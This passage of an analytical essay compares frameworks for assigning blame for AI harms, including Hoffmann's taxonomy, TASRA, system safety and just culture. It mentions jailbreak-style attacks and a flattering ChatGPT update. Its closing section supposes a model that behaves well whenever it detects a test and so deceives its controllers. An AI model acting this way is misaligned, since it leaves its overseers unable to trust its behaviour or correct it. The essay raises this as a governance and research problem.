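| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude pictures |
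| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | State hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attack | Someone interferes with the system itself | Tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or is biased | A flawed program cutting disabled people's care in Arkansas |
| Failure of human oversight | People fail to catch or correct the system's mistakes | Staff accepting false accusations of cheating in a language test |
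| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where someone puts it | Starbucks' scheduling software making workers' hours unpredictable |

Harm by design fills a gap in Shah and colleagues' taxonomy, where the developer never intends harm. Hoffmann's examples of it include weapons, which armies may use lawfully, and online marketplaces accused of rigging their search results to favour their own products. Neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" describes the Starbucks case well, because the company wanted to save money and overlooked its workers' need for regular hours.

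Failures of oversight could easily become a new way to blame the person nearest the machine. In the language test, voice recognition software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, and two members of staff had to agree before the testing company declared a result invalid. Staff judged more than half of the flagged tests invalid, which led the British government to cancel visas. Hoffmann doesn't put all the blame on these reviewers, because people tend to trust a machine's answer and the testing company evidently never checked the overall pattern, which should have looked absurd. In another case, American doctors feared losing their licences if they overruled software that scored patients' risk of opioid misuse, so they relied on it too heavily.

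Hoffmann also sorted a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures played a part in 89 of them. In 48 of the 200, the public evidence didn't show whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm. Anyone who called those cases "misuse" would be guessing that the developer was innocent.

The scheme has a similar bias. Hoffmann recognises that companies can be negligent or reckless, but classifies borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, which the company itself usually holds. A firm that knew its product would hurt people could therefore end up in the same category as one that did not know.

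*TASRA*, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), comes closer to separating those firms. It sorts large-scale risks by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as a group, and whether they act deliberately. One category, wilful indifference, covers AI makers who knowingly allow harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit. This is almost exactly the category Krueger found missing from "accident" and "misuse". It would include a company that saw its chatbot flattering people in distress and launched it anyway. But the scheme is better at separating companies by what they knew than by how careful they were, because a company that skipped its tests and one that tested carefully could both fall under harm that turned out worse than expected.

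### How the framings compare

| Framing | Who it names | Remedy it suggests | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | Refusals, monitoring and prosecution | Safeguards the developer could have built |
| Misalignment or accident | The AI system and perhaps its designers | Better training and testing | Who approved the release and what they knew |
| Structural risk | Competitors and governments as a group | Rules for every company | One company's own fault |
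| System safety | Everyone with some control, from testers to regulators | Better feedback, clearer duties and the power to stop a launch | How much each party is to blame |
| Mulligan and colleagues | Whoever is best placed to act | Work shared among companies, governments and charities | Who compensates victims |
| Hoffmann | Developers, deployers, users or attackers, depending on the mechanism | A different remedy for each mechanism | Negligence and recklessness |
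| Critch and Russell | Whoever acted, and whether they meant to | Different measures for indifference, crime and unintended harm | The difference between careful and careless companies |

The older labels have the advantage of speed. An engineer who learns that a problem is misuse knows roughly which defences to consider, whereas an analysis of the whole organisation might take weeks. The alternatives mostly make company decisions easier to see, but no experiment seems to have tested whether people who read such an analysis assign blame any differently.

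### When everybody is responsible

System safety can spread responsibility so widely that nobody is held to account. The chapter *Balancing Accountability and Learning* in *Behind Human Error*, a book in the same tradition, holds that "the source of accidents is the system, not its component parts". A company could welcome that claim. In the invented arson case, an analyst would list the executives as one of seven parties, alongside the man, the raters, the safety team, the head of product, the rival company and the legislature.

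Dobbe replies that people misread system safety when they use it to move accountability from humans to the system, and that the method has produced better ways to hold individuals accountable. The second claim is true of role-responsibility, since the method assigns each controller a duty, but less true of blame, because the method provides no way to weigh one person's failure against another's.

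Dobbe's conditions for control offer a partial solution. Someone who had both the power to prevent a harm and good information about it is usually more to blame than someone who had only one of these. This points to the head of product and any executives who knew about the dropped tests in the arson case, and to the people who approved the ChatGPT update. A court would still have to decide what a reasonable person would have done in their position.

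### Learning without blame

The last of Leveson's seven lessons, as Dobbe quotes it, is that "blame is the enemy of safety". People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, so nobody learns from them. According to an opinion article in The BMJ, the US aviation regulator had promised not to use pilots' reports of certain safety incidents to prosecute them. When it withdrew the promise in 1972, the number of reports collapsed.

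This conflicts with liability, which depends on finding out who did wrong. If a victim's lawyer can quote a company's honest account of its mistakes, the next account will probably be shorter. A cautious lawyer would delete a sentence like OpenAI's admission that it made "the wrong call".

Aviation handles part of the conflict with what it calls a just culture. Under the *Just Culture Manifesto*, organisations don't punish front-line staff for decisions that fit their training and experience, but they don't tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. An AI company could likewise protect a tester who missed a problem and still dismiss a manager who hid a test result. The company itself can still be held responsible and made to compensate victims, even if the employee involved isn't punished.

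A just culture also depends on the people in charge. Even in aviation, which is known for learning from its mistakes, Dobbe describes how Boeing, under pressure from competitors, bypassed certain checks on how the 737 MAX's new engines would affect its automatic controls, and two of the aircraft crashed. If investigators had been lenient with Boeing's executives for the sake of learning, they would have protected the people with the most control.

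### What outsiders can't see

An analyst needs to know who could stop a launch, what they had read and what they believed. The engineers who design a system can find this out, but victims, journalists and most regulators can't. Everything in the table on the ChatGPT update comes from OpenAI, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover decisions by OpenAI's staff. A company that controls the evidence can end the control structure just below the chief executive.

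Labels such as "misuse" can be applied with less information, which partly explains their appeal. But people often lack the information to apply even these labels correctly, as Hoffmann's 48 unclear incidents show. Hoffmann wants governments to require detailed incident reports, and Mulligan and colleagues want outside experts involved before a release. Outsiders without such access can still use Leveson's method to work out what to ask for.

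They also have to agree on what counts as a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used the method where everyone agrees about what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crashing. But many users liked the flattering version of ChatGPT, so if managers had listed losing customers as the only loss, the update might have passed the analysis. Dobbe admits that these methods can impose the views of the powerful, and wants the people most at risk to take part.

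### Systems that work against their controllers

The lander's sensors misled its software by accident, but an AI system might mislead its controllers because of aims it picked up in training. If a model behaved well whenever it detected a test, its developers would get plenty of feedback, all of it reassuring, and would be wrong about what the model does elsewhere. A diagram of who reports to whom wouldn't reveal the problem.

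System safety can partly account for a misaligned model. Leveson and Thomas treat software as a possible controller, and they say the method also works for cybersecurity, where attackers try to defeat the defences. An analyst could therefore include the model as a controller whose actions and reports may not be trustworthy. But developers may not know what a misaligned model is aiming for, whereas security staff can usually guess what a thief wants. Developers would still need research on the model itself, and the term "misalignment" is useful for pointing to that need.

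Dobbe accepts that the flexibility of AI makes it hard to describe the process people are supposed to control, and *Unsafe at any AUC* lists as an open question whether Leveson's approach will work for AI. Dobbe adds that system safety could help people decide whether to use AI for a task at all. If a developer can't say what evidence would reveal that its model was deceiving it, one of Dobbe's four conditions for control is not met, and the people who approve the launch are responsible for going ahead anyway.
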